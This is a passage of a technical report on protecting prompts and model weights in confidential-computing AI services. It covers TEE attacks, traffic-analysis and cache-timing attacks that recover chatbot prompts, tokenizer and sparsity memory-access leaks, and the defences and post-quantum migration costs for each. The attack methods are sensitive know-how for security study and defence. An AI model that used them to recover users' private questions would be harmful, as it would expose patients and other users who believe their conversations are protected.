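Other fixes need the customer's help. In November 2026, AMD reversed its statement that Zen 5 processors were safe from the scheduler attacks on which Skyfall builds, and disclosed a new variant. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines. To stop leaks between programs inside one virtual machine, customers had to patch its operating system and then stop and start it, because a reboot was not enough. Google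 did not say how customers could tell when their machine was ready for that step. Until November, a verifier that relied on AMD's statement would have had no reason to trust a Zen 5 machine less because of these flaws.

An update also doesn't recover weights or long-lived TLS keys that a host copied before the operator installed it. The model owner can replace a stolen TLS key, but replacing stolen weights means training a new model.

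### From the laboratory to the field

Mior succeeded in 1,000 out of 1,000 attempts, so it works reliably once the attacker has the necessary control, but this rate doesn't measure how often attackers obtain that control. The researchers owned their server and could install any BIOS. At a large cloud company, the same attack would require someone who could change both the hypervisor and the start-up firmware of production machines, ideally without being noticed by colleagues.

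SecurityWeek considers rogue employees of a cloud provider and sophisticated intruders in its systems the most likely attackers, and thought StackWarp was unlikely to be used in real attacks. A provider acting under a court order should be included too, because it could make the changes openly within the company. The Hacker News found no reports of exploitation in Google's or AMD's bulletins on the three scheduler flaws that Google warned about, and none of the flaws was in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 12 November.

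That evidence covers only those three flaws, and the catalogue would probably not include attacks by a malicious operator anyway, because it depends on somebody noticing them. In these attacks, the victim receives a valid attestation report and a normal answer, and the attacker controls the server's logs.

A successful attack also affects the parties differently. The Mior team points out that the attack gains nothing against ordinary virtual machines, because they already trust their host. A patient whose chatbot loses its protection is as exposed as users of most chatbots already are, but she believes she is protected. A company that put its weights on another firm's servers only because of the TEE could lose its model.

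## Measurements of what a working enclave still reveals

Even if nobody has broken the TEE and nobody can decrypt the connection, an observer can still measure packet sizes, packet arrival times and how quickly the server answers each request. A hostile host can also tell which parts of memory a protected program uses, even though it can't read them. Researchers have used all of these measurements to learn about users' prompts, and in some tests they recovered most of the words.

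Post-quantum cryptography changes none of these results. The packets of an answer keep the same sizes and timing, and nothing changes in the server's caches or memory. An observer who records traffic can already read its patterns without a quantum computer.

### What a streamed answer gives away

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the letters but not how many there are, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. If that constant were 50 bytes, "Talk to your doctor" might cross the network as four messages of 54, 53, 55 and 57 bytes, counting the spaces. An observer could subtract 50 from each and get the length of every token.

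Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky exploited this in 2024 by training a language model to guess sentences that fit a given sequence of lengths. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried to identify the subject of a conversation, not its wording. They had a language model write 100 versions of one question, whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained three types of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations using only packet sizes and timing.

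Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic, and recall, the share of on-topic conversations that get flagged. A perfect classifier gets 100% and a random one about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and packet sizes alone were enough for most of them. Scores for Google's and Amazon's models were lower, between 71% and 84%. All 100 questions asked much the same thing, so the answers probably resembled each other more than answers on a broad subject like "health" would.

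### When the topic is rare

Nearly half of the conversations in that test were about money laundering, a far higher share than in real traffic. Suppose a mobile network wants to find customers who ask about antidepressants in pregnancy. Its classifier catches half of those conversations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others.

In a test with 10,000 conversations on the topic and 10,000 on other things, the classifier flags 5,000 correctly and 10 wrongly, so its precision is 99.8%. If only 100 of a million real conversations were on the topic, it would flag 50 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, and its precision would be below 5%.

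To account for this problem, McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. They report 100% precision for 17 models when the observer finds only 5% to 20% of the target conversations. Their numbers fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions. One false alarm in 2,340 is 4.27 in 10,000, so a classifier with 50% recall would have a precision of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27), or 10.5%, which is what they report for four models. A projected 100% therefore seems to mean only that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 800 would do the same about one time in 20, and at 20% recall its real precision would be under 2%. McDonald and Bar Or caution that the projections extrapolate from a small test set.

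The observer can also do better than these numbers suggest by watching the same person repeatedly. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, two conversations in a row would both trigger false alarms only once in a million times if the errors were independent, though they probably aren't, since people return to similar subjects. Relays that hide a user's address from the service don't prevent her mobile network from doing this, because it carries her traffic before it reaches the relay.

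### From the subject to the wording

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 60,000 recorded encrypted exchanges with ten open models. A classifier identified the model correctly 97.7% of the time from the sizes and timing of the traffic. It sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. Some of that accuracy came from the length of the prompt, and it fell to 67.4% when the classifier used only the answer's traffic. The researchers also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten types of task, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis. Traffic from a single agent revealed the team's task 66.5% to 78% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised.

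These tests ran on the researchers' own server, so the packets didn't pick up the delays of a real internet connection. The observer also knew every possible answer in advance, unlike an observer of real traffic.

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover whole conversations from network traffic, including on services that pad or group their packets. The attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records many conversations along with their traffic. NetEcho then finds the recordings whose traffic most resembles the victim's. A language model writes an answer that fits both those examples and the victim's packets, and another model guesses the question behind it, over several rounds.

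On a medical application, NetEcho recovered about 80% of the information in users' prompts and 65% of that in the answers. On a legal application, the figures were 55% and 80%. Zhang and colleagues aim for text at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so a successful reconstruction can still get details wrong. The attack works better on narrow applications, where most conversations are similar. A hospital's chatbot largely fits that description, and the patient's question about her antidepressant might be one of a few hundred common ones.

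### Drafting ahead

Speculative decoding makes a model faster. A small model, or some faster method, drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The server sends several tokens together when the draft is right and one when it is wrong. Drafts are usually right for stock phrases and wrong for unusual words, so one answer might leave the server in groups of 4, 1, 1, 3 and 1 tokens, and another in different groups. The group sizes affect the timing and size of the packets.

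In *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024), Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues recorded these patterns for 50 questions about diseases and trained a classifier to recognise them. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. When the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, was 0.3, the classifier identified the question in 77.6% to 100% of cases, depending on which of four drafting methods the server used. At 1.0, the range was 24% to 99.6%. The lowest figures came from the method running on vLLM, the only production-grade server in the test.

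That attacker knew the exact list of questions. When Wei and colleagues instead trained the classifier on questions about 50 common diseases, as a stand-in for what users asked, it still identified the disease or symptom 20% to 40% of the time. Hiding the length of each token doesn't solve this, because the number of tokens in a packet still varies.

### Padding and batching

As a defence, a service can add random text to each message, send tokens in batches, or send fake packets between the real ones. Wei and colleagues also tested padding every packet to the same size. The table's "score" is McDonald and Bar Or's combined score. Their rows are for GPT-4o mini, on which these defences worked unusually poorly. For most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk.

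| Defence | Measured effect | Price | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each token | Score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | A little extra data | Cloudflare after the 2024 attack; OpenAI and Microsoft in 2025 |
| Batches of five tokens | Score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in jumps | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba send batches, probably for other reasons |
| Fake packets | Score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | None known |
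| Random padding against speculative decoding | Accuracy cut by 70% | Up to 8.7 times the data per packet | None known |
| Fixed-size packets against speculative decoding | Accuracy cut by 98% | 230 times the data per packet | None known |

The last overhead, a factor of 230, adds little data in absolute terms. A 500-token answer is a little over 2 kilobytes of text, so it would grow to about half a megabyte, less than many phone photos. The extra bandwidth would be a noticeable cost for a company answering hundreds of millions of questions a day, but probably not for a hospital. An observer could still see the packets' timing unless the server also sent them at a fixed rate, which delays the answer.

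McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or think the padding on Microsoft's service probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, although a score of 92.9% is still high. Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They surveyed seven common ways to deploy a chatbot and found that only one had full defences. Companies that build on someone else's model often can't change how it streams.

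A service that uses a TEE has to pad its messages inside the TEE. A hostile host sees each message as it comes out, so it could ignore any padding added later.

### Shared prompt caches

A server can also save work by keeping the KV cache of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt starts with the same text, so the second request gets its first token sooner. If all customers share one cache, any of them can send a guess, such as the patient's question word for word, and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody else has asked the question recently. The attacker needs no access to the network or the server, and a TEE would process the guess like any other request.

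*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) describes timing tests of 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. The tests detected caching at eight. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, including an end to cache sharing between organisations.

According to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), separate caches are the obvious defence, and most providers now keep one per account or organisation. However, separate caches lead to repeated work. If 1,000 patients use a chatbot that starts every conversation with the same 2,000 tokens of hospital instructions, the server processes those tokens once with a shared cache and 1,000 times with per-user caches. Sharing only the text that the hospital wrote would keep most of the saving.

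Fahey asks whether a gateway can undo the separation. OpenRouter forwards requests from many users to many providers. If it does so under one organisation's credentials, the provider may treat thousands of users as one customer and put them all in the same cache. A company that buys its model through such a gateway should therefore check whose account its requests arrive under.

### Which entries the tokenizer reads

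The attacks above need only a network connection. A hostile host can learn much more, because it manages the protected machine's memory. The following attacks use only memory addresses, unlike the ciphertext attacks in earlier sections, which compared encrypted values.

Hornetz and colleagues used the memory tracking described in the previous section to read prompts from a machine protected by TDX. This works because each fragment in the tokenizer's table has its own place in memory. The host can block the machine's access to a page and get a notification when the program next needs that page. Cache timing then narrows the location to 64 bytes.

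The host must first learn where each fragment is. Hornetz and colleagues sent the program about 4,000 prompts made of repeated words and watched which pages it used. This took about six hours, but the layout stays the same until the program restarts. Once they knew the layout, they needed only one observation per prompt. They tested 500 single-sentence questions and used a language model to clean up the results. The recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, and more than half of the questions were recovered exactly. In a test with invented personal details, they recovered the US Social Security number exactly in 90.8% of cases with one model and 99.8% with the other.

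The victim was a one-core machine running a very small model for one user at a time. A busy server that tokenizes many prompts at once might be harder to track. Moving the model to a protected GPU would not help, since tokenization normally stays on the CPU. The attacker needs only the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, and not its weights.

Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2025. AMD responded in May 2026 much as Intel had, and advised developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Vendors who build on these chips may also exclude such leaks from what they protect against. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for running protected services on rented clusters, lists cache timing and page-access patterns among the attacks it doesn't address.

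### Hiding the lookups

Following AMD's advice is difficult for a tokenizer, because it works by looking things up. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the lookups reveal. A common type of tokenizer splits a word into letters and merges neighbouring pairs in an order set by a table. For "safe" it might look up s+a, a+f and f+e. If it then looks up sa+f, the s and the a must have merged. Anyone with a copy of the table can reconstruct the whole process from the addresses of the lookups.

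Oblivious memory breaks the connection between an address and its contents. In one version, the program shuffles a table of, say, 100 entries into a secret order and adds 10 blanks. It keeps the entries it has already fetched in a small private list, which it scans in full at every lookup. If it needs one of those entries again, it reads a blank instead. Over ten lookups, the host sees reads from ten different places, whichever entries the program needed. The program then has to reshuffle everything.

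Hornetz and colleagues tried a different oblivious design and found that it made each lookup 52 to 369 times slower. They considered this acceptable for short prompts because a lookup still took only microseconds. Lee and colleagues disagree, because a tuned version of that design in a complete serving system made the wait for the first token 3.1 times as long on average for prompts of 2,000 to 100,000 words. The shuffled table performed even worse because reshuffling made the tokenizer 114 times slower, compared with 3.6 times slower without it.

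OTRO therefore reshuffles in the background. A tokenizer's tables never change while the server runs, so OTRO can keep several shuffled copies (26 to 40 in these tests) and use one while it reshuffles others. It also splits a long prompt into chunks and tokenizes one chunk while the GPU processes the one before it.

On a TDX server with an H100, three of the four models tested produced their first token for a 100,000-word prompt 2.4% to 4.1% sooner with the oblivious tokenizer than with an ordinary one. The speedup came from processing the prompt in chunks, not from the oblivious lookups, and the ordinary system would presumably gain from chunking too. At 2,000 words, the wait was about twice as long as with the ordinary tokenizer, but still only around a quarter of a second. The fourth model, the small Gemma-3-4B, processes prompts so quickly that the reshuffling couldn't keep up, and its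 wait was 1.4 to 1.9 times as long even for long prompts. The copies take 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory. Under heavy load, the server's throughput stayed within 2% of normal.

OTRO still reveals the length of the prompt. Lee and colleagues imagined an observer who knows that a prompt is one of 20,000 real ones. Knowing its length narrows it down to the equivalent of about 46 candidates. Also knowing the number of lookups would cut that to three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups until the total is a multiple of 1,600, which brings the number of candidates back to nearly 46. For the patient's one-line question, the dummy lookups would take up to a tenth of a second. For prompts longer than 500 bytes, length alone leaves about two candidates, and the only complete remedy is to pad every prompt to the maximum length the model accepts. Real prompts come from a far larger set than 20,000, so an actual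 observer would learn less.

Lee and colleagues built OTRO into two widely used open-source programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's tokenizer library, but they report only laboratory tests.

### Leaks from skipped work

An oblivious tokenizer protects the text during tokenization, but if the model also runs on the CPU, its computation can leak information about the text. For any given token, many of a model's neurons output zero. Some serving programs save time by not loading those neurons' weights, so which weights they load depends on the text.

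*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on one such program, PowerInfer, running inside a machine protected by TDX. The host watched the memory pages holding the weights of 100 neurons in the model's first layer and recorded which pages the program used for each token. It then ran its own copy of the model, tried likely next words in order, and kept the first one that produced the same pattern. The recovered prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between texts and gives a perfect match a score of 1. The monitoring slowed PowerInfer by only 3.7% to 7.2%.

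The attacker needs the weights of the base model, which anyone can download if the model is open. Fine-tuning the model privately didn't stop the attack, though the host then had to watch 400 neurons. The defence is to load all the weights every time, which gives up the saving in computation. Jo and colleagues put that saving at 32% of the computation for one model with 6.7 billion weights. A service that runs its model on a protected GPU avoids this attack, because the host can't watch the GPU's memory in the same way.

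## Post-quantum key exchange and signatures in the serving stack

Padding and shuffled tables hide patterns that could reveal information about a prompt, but someone who records the connection and later breaks its key exchange could still read the whole prompt. A large quantum computer would threaten that key exchange, along with the public-key algorithms that protect the link to the GPU, the key to the model weights and the attestation reports.

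### What Shor's algorithm breaks

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find the length of a repeating pattern. This is enough to break RSA and Diffie-Hellman, because the secrets in both can be worked out from such patterns. The toy RSA key in the StackWarp example had the public number 33. Dividing successive powers of 5 by 33 leaves the remainders 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 10. Halfway along, at the fifth power, the remainder is 23. The numbers on either side of it are 22, which shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24, which shares the factor 3, and these two factors are the secret primes.

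A real RSA key has a public number of more than 600 digits, so the pattern is far too long to list. A quantum computer can apply the calculation to a huge range of exponents at once, then use an operation called the quantum Fourier transform to find the pattern's length.

The key exchange fails in a similar way. The phone's public number, 17, was the remainder of 5⁷. The remainders of 5ᵃ × 17ᵇ don't change when a rises by 7 and b falls by 1, so an attacker who finds this pattern learns the phone's secret, 7. Elliptic curves have the same kind of pattern, so they fail too.

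AES has no known pattern of this kind. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among N in about √N steps, or about 2⁶⁴ steps for a 128-bit key and 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit key. At a billion steps a second, 2⁶⁴ steps take nearly 600 years, and a hundred quantum computers would be only ten times faster than one. Hashes also resist quantum attacks fairly well. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) recommends SHA-384 or longer for boot measurements, and TDX's registers already use SHA-384.

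Memory encryption and bulk traffic therefore need longer keys at most. Intel (2026) says that it has completed its move to larger symmetric keys and that its Xeon 6 processors with P-cores were the first server chips with quantum-resistant memory encryption. Longer keys don't stop the interposer attacks, because ciphertext under a 256-bit key still repeats.

### ML-KEM with small numbers

ML-KEM is a key encapsulation mechanism. One side publishes a public key, and the other uses it to send a secret that only the first can recover. Its security depends on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors.

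Suppose an attacker knows these two equations, in which only the last two digits of each result count:

41x + 17y = 57
62x + 73y = 32

School algebra gives x = 3 and y = 2. Adding 1 to the first result and subtracting 1 from the second changes them to 58 and 31, and algebra then gives x = 13 and y = 25, which is far from the secret. With two unknowns, an attacker can still try every pair of small numbers, but ML-KEM-768, the middle of three sizes, has 768 unknowns and works with remainders after division by 3,329.

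With these numbers, the patient's phone could send one secret bit to the TEE as follows.

1. **Key generation.** The TEE picks the secret numbers 3 and 2. It publishes the four coefficients and the two noisy results, 58 and 31.
2. **Encapsulation.** The phone wants to send a 1, which it represents as 50. (It would represent a 0 as 0.) It picks its own small secrets, 2 and 1, and uses them to combine the TEE's numbers, adding small errors of its own:

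   41 × 2 + 62 × 1 + 1 = 145, so it sends 45
   17 × 2 + 73 × 1 − 1 = 106, so it sends 6
   58 × 2 + 31 × 1 + 1 + 50 = 198, so it sends 98

3. **Decapsulation.** The TEE computes 98 − (3 × 45 + 2 × 6) = −49, which is the same as 51 when only the last two digits count. This is much closer to 50 than to 0, so the bit is 1.

The secrets 3 and 2 cancel the large terms and leave only the 50 and a few small errors. An eavesdropper cannot do this without the secrets. The real algorithm sends 256 bits at once, and both sides derive a session key from them. The TEE also repeats the phone's calculation and compares the results. This check stops an attacker from learning the secret key by sending slightly altered messages and watching how the TEE responds.

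The ML-KEM standard dates from August 2024. *A Non-Invasive Cloud-Based Migration Strategy for Post-Quantum Cybersecurity in Smart HVAC Systems* (2026) rates ML-KEM-768 as roughly as strong as AES with a 192-bit key. ML-KEM keeps its keys small by generating its coefficients from a shorter list with a regular structure. That structure might also help an attacker, and cryptanalysis from 2026 has made this concern more pressing.

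### ML-DSA and hash-based signatures

ML-DSA also uses noisy equations. Its signer computes a signature much as in the toy TEE.fail example, 6 + (3 × 5) = 21, where 6 was the one-time secret and 3 the private key, but with long lists of small numbers. If the result is too close to the edge of its permitted range, it could reveal something about the private key, so the signer discards it and tries again. This usually takes four or five attempts. The verifier puts the signature into the public equations and checks that the answer, after rounding, matches what the signer committed to.

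The security of hash-based signatures depends only on the strength of a hash function. D'Onghia and Lioy prefer them for firmware because cryptographers have studied hashes for much longer than lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The schemes LMS and XMSS use a large set of one-time keys, and using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. For firmware, the chip maker can track used keys in one place, and the chip only has to verify signatures. For attestation, each chip signs, so it would have to track its own used keys, even through a power cut. SLH-DSA avoids this tracking, but its signatures are 7,856 to 49,856 bytes long.

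### Which algorithms the stack uses now

| Point in the serving system | Algorithm now | Post-quantum replacement | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's phone to the TEE | The service chooses. Usually an elliptic curve, alone or combined with ML-KEM | ML-KEM, alone or combined with a curve | The service, in software |
| Virtual machine to the GPU | NVIDIA: Diffie-Hellman, then AES-256 | ML-KEM, then AES-256 | NVIDIA, in firmware and drivers |
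| Key that decrypts the weights | The model owner chooses. RSA in Kostal and colleagues' sample | ML-KEM | The model owner, in software |
| Attestation reports | Intel: ECDSA P-256. AMD and NVIDIA: ECDSA P-384 | ML-DSA | The chip makers, partly in new hardware |
| Certificates above the attestation key | Intel: ECDSA P-256. AMD: RSA-4096. NVIDIA: ECDSA P-384 | ML-DSA or SLH-DSA | The chip makers |
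| Firmware signatures | Intel boot manifests: LMS, optionally with RSA or ECDSA | LMS or XMSS | The chip makers, mostly in new hardware |
| Memory encryption | AES | AES-256 | The chip makers, in new hardware |

ECDSA is the usual elliptic-curve signature algorithm, and P-256 and P-384 are two standard curves. Intel's TDX report format uses a P-256 signature, and Intel states that every product with TDX supports ECDSA attestation. AMD's SEV-SNP firmware specification lists P-384, and AMD signs the certificates above each chip's key with 4,096-bit RSA. NVIDIA lists P-384 in its documentation for switch systems and in NVIDIA (2025), which covers network devices. Its open-source verifier also uses P-384 to check H100 reports.

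Firmware signing has moved furthest toward post-quantum cryptography. Intel (2024) describes LMS signatures on manifests, the signed files that Intel's privileged start-up modules verify as a server boots. Intel first analysed whether one LMS key could produce enough signatures for the manifests. Where a chip stores the hash of an older key, server makers can combine LMS with RSA or ECDSA until they are ready to rely on LMS alone.

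The host can use software alone to save the encrypted tokens in the GPU link's staging buffer and the messages that set up the session. According to Nertney, that set-up uses Diffie-Hellman, so anyone who can later break it would obtain all 44 session keys and could read the prompts and any weights that crossed the bus. A service could therefore protect the connection to the phone with ML-KEM and still expose the same prompt to anyone with a quantum computer and a recording of the GPU link.

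Only NVIDIA can fix this. SPDM, the protocol that sets up the GPU session, added post-quantum algorithms in version 1.4 in 2025, but the NVIDIA switch and network devices described above use version 1.1. Intel's *Securing the Future* mentions work on adding post-quantum algorithms to SPDM and TLS, but both ends of the link have to support them.

### Recorded prompts and Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for whether a migration is already late. If the years the data must stay secret plus the years the migration will take exceed the years until someone can break the algorithm, some data will become readable too early.

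Suppose the patient is 30 and wants her question about antidepressants to stay private for 50 years. The service needs 3 years to move every connection to ML-KEM, and someone breaks elliptic curves in 15. Then

50 + 3 = 53 > 15

A question she sends just before the service finishes migrating must stay secret until year 53 but becomes readable in year 15, so it is exposed for 38 years. To prevent any exposure, the service would have had to finish migrating 35 years ago. Migrating faster can't protect questions that attackers have already recorded, but it reduces how many more they can record.

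The test gives different answers for other parts of the system. The figures below are illustrative.

| What needs protection | Years it must hold | Migration time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's question | 50 | 3 | 53 |
| Model weights sent to a server | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Signature on a live attestation report | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the break came in 9 years, the weights would be safe, but the question and the attestation reports would not. The phone checks the signature within seconds, so the signature doesn't need to stay secret for years, but migrating it takes a long time. Steve Orrin, Intel's chief technologist for the US federal government, told Boger that a new hardware feature takes about five years to reach the market. The table adds five years for operators to retire older servers. Intel has already started, so its actual figure should be lower.

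Key exchange should still come first, because sessions recorded today could be decrypted later and services can switch to post-quantum key exchange in software. The TEE only needs to include a hash of its ML-KEM key in the attestation report, as it can with any other key. The chip can keep signing with ECDSA for now, because forging that signature years later would not decrypt an old session.

D'Onghia and Lioy disagree in part, arguing that signatures also need long-term security because attackers can collect them and attack them later. This is true of a firmware signing key that a chip will still trust in 15 years, or of a saved report that a company shows to a regulator as evidence. A report containing the phone's nonce doesn't need long-term security because it is useful only for that connection.

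### Keys that nobody can replace

Once attackers can forge signatures, they no longer need to extract keys from chips, because the public keys in the certificates are enough. An attacker who worked out the private half of Intel's root key could certify any number of fake processors.

Chip makers can reduce this risk for existing hardware by creating a new ML-DSA root key and using it to sign new certificates for old chips. Phones could receive the new root in an update. The attacker would then have to break the key of an individual chip, but one broken key is enough to pass off any server as protected unless the phone also checks who owns that chip.

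The keys lowest in the chain of trust are harder to change. Gu and colleagues describe how NVIDIA burns an identity key into each H100 during manufacture, and that key signs the certificate for the attestation key. New firmware might be able to produce an ML-DSA attestation key, but an attacker who had broken the identity key could still certify a different one, and the phone would accept it. Once elliptic-curve cryptography is broken, the owner of such a GPU could not prove remotely that it is genuine, even if nobody had attacked it.

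### What the larger keys cost

The common hybrid key exchange combines the curve X25519 with ML-KEM-768. An X25519 public key is 32 bytes, while an ML-KEM-768 public key is 1,184 bytes and the encapsulated secret is 1,088 bytes.

Attestation can be compared by counting the signatures and public keys that the phone must receive, excluding the root keys it already has. For Intel, *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, describes a signed report, a certificate for the attestation key and an Intel certificate for the processor's own key. Adding the certificate for Intel's intermediate authority brings the total to four signatures and three public keys. The H100's chain has five signatures and four public keys. An ML-DSA-65 public key is 1,952 bytes and a signature is 3,309 bytes, according to Quijano-Nguyen in an Intel post.

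| What crosses the network | Classical | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange, phone to server | 32 bytes | 1,216 (hybrid) |
| Key exchange, server to phone | 32 | 1,120 (hybrid) |
| Intel report and certificates | 448 | 19,092 (ML-DSA-65) |
| H100 report and certificates | 864 | 24,353 (ML-DSA-65) |
| Processor and one GPU together | 1,312 | 43,445 (ML-DSA-65) |

These totals leave out names, dates and measurements, which don't change. The hybrid exchange adds about 2.3 kilobytes and usually pushes the phone's first message into a second packet. The attestation data grows by a factor of 33. On a 10-megabit connection, 43 kilobytes takes about 35 milliseconds to send, plus a round trip or two because servers send only a small burst of data before waiting for a reply. A patient would hardly notice the delay, but a server with eight GPUs would have to send about 214 kilobytes, which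 matters more to software that opens many short connections.

A verification service can avoid most of this by checking the chain itself and sending the phone one signed verdict, but the phone then has to trust that service. FN-DSA, another lattice signature, has much smaller keys and signatures. With its smallest version, the data for a processor and one GPU would come to about 12 kilobytes, but at a lower security level. D'Onghia and Lioy also point out that FN-DSA needs floating-point hardware, which simple security processors may lack.

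### Hybrid or post-quantum alone

A hybrid exchange runs ML-KEM alongside an elliptic-curve exchange and feeds both shared secrets into the session key, so an attacker has to break both. This is useful because ML-KEM is young and may have an undiscovered weakness. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate for standardisation, in about an hour on a single processor core. An attacker could then have decrypted any recorded session that relied on SIKE alone, but not one that also used an elliptic curve. New ML-KEM software is also likely to contain mistakes, and the curve protects against some of them.

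The curve adds this protection with little overhead. It accounts for only 64 of the 2,336 bytes in the hybrid exchange, and its calculations take a fraction of a millisecond.

Supporters of using ML-KEM alone argue that a second algorithm adds code to write and test, and that operators will have to migrate again when they remove the curve. The US list of approved algorithms for national security systems, as Intel summarises it, includes only ML-KEM for key exchange. Orrin argues that systems should be able to switch algorithms easily because any new one might fail, a point that matters to both sides.

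The hybrid protects against an attacker who can break ML-KEM but has no quantum computer. It doesn't protect the patient's question from someone who stores the encrypted traffic for 40 years and then has both a quantum computer and an attack on ML-KEM. For secrets that have to last that long, ML-KEM or another post-quantum algorithm must be secure on its own. A service could use the larger ML-KEM-1024, or add a second post-quantum algorithm based on different mathematics, such as Classic McEliece, though even its smallest public key is about 261 kilobytes.

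Over the next several years, though, the risk of an unexpected weakness in ML-KEM justifies 64 extra bytes. Hybrid exchange seems the better choice for prompts, as long as the service has a plan to remove the curve later.

### Measured prototypes

Researchers have built prototypes of post-quantum attestation for several kinds of device. These prototypes show that the algorithms are fast enough, but not how to replace keys inside chips, which is the hardest problem in servers.

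*Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (Papalamprou, Fotos and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest match to releasing a key for model weights. A verifier first checks signed hashes of the attestation software and of the encrypted circuit design for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reprogrammed. It then sends the key that decrypts the design, protected by a key encapsulation mechanism. Weights could replace the circuit design with little change to the protocol.

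One study compared elliptic-curve cryptography with four post-quantum combinations, running each 100 times on a data-centre FPGA card and on a smaller embedded board. Early versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their highest security levels added about 2% to the total time on both devices. Delivering the key took noticeably longer with McEliece.

The 2% figure is low partly because setting up the data-centre card took about 3.8 seconds whichever algorithms it used. The infrastructure provider generated the signing key and ran the signing software on an ordinary processor, so it could sign reports itself. Those reports would therefore give little assurance to a patient who distrusts the provider.

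Signing adds more overhead when a device has to report repeatedly. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) addresses industrial controllers, which may stay in use for decades. An earlier study found that hash-based signing took up 88% to 99% of the time for each attestation round trip on such controllers. Saving the state of the one-time keys before each signature also limited the system to 217 signatures a second.

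AMORT-V1 needs far fewer signatures because it signs reports in batches. The device and the central controller agree on a key through ML-KEM, and the device uses that key to add a short authentication code to each report. The controller periodically signs a single hash that covers the whole batch. On a test network of seven Raspberry Pi 5 computers, this cut the controller's workload by a factor of 90 compared with an ML-DSA signature on every report, or 878 when the controller also had to save its records to permanent storage.

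The authentication code cannot prove to an outsider which device wrote a report, because the controller holds the same key and could have written the report itself. Das and colleagues therefore have the device attach a second code, whose key it reveals only after the controller has signed the batch. They also found a mistake in an earlier version of their protocol that would have let the controller drop one of a device's reports and insert another record without leaving a gap in the numbering.

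An AI service could use a similar method to repeat attestation during a long session, with one ML-DSA signature at the start and codes that take little computation afterwards. An auditor reviewing the reports months later would need the second code, but the patient's phone wouldn't, because it checks the reports itself. Signing speed is probably not the main obstacle for servers. The Hygon processor in the TLSLatch tests already took about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each report, and a modern server core can usually compute an ML-DSA signature in well under one millisecond.

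### When the enclave leaks its keys

Post-quantum algorithms protect against attackers who try to compute a secret key from public information. The laboratory attacks on TEEs extracted keys from memory or the processor, which works regardless of the algorithm.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a secret root seed from AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, the EPYC Milan series. AMD combines this seed with the firmware versions to derive each chip's signing key, so anyone with the seed can compute the key for any version, including the latest, and forge attestation reports that pass every check. If AMD had used the seed to derive post-quantum ML-DSA keys, an attacker could have computed those as well.

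ML-DSA might not stop an interposer either. Signing also uses one-time secrets that pass through memory, and an attacker who learned enough of them could recover the private key. The TEE.fail method might not transfer directly, because the calculations are different. But D'Onghia and Lioy warn that ML-DSA is vulnerable to side-channel attacks and needs careful programming. On current servers, the code would have to account for memory ciphertext that repeats.

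An attacker who steals an ML-KEM private key can also decrypt recorded traffic without a quantum computer. If a service puts one ML-KEM public key in its attestation report and phones encrypt 1,000 prompts an hour to it for a week, a single theft would expose up to 168,000 prompts, including those sent before the break-in. If the TEE instead creates a new key for each connection and deletes it afterwards, the attacker can read only the sessions open at the time and any that start while the access lasts.

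## Cryptanalysis and the state of migration in December 2026

Cryptography can fail because a key is stolen or because the algorithm itself is weak. Between July and December 2026, AI models found mathematical weaknesses in several cryptographic algorithms, including some that now protect the internet. The most serious finding is the least documented because the companies behind it have not named the algorithms.

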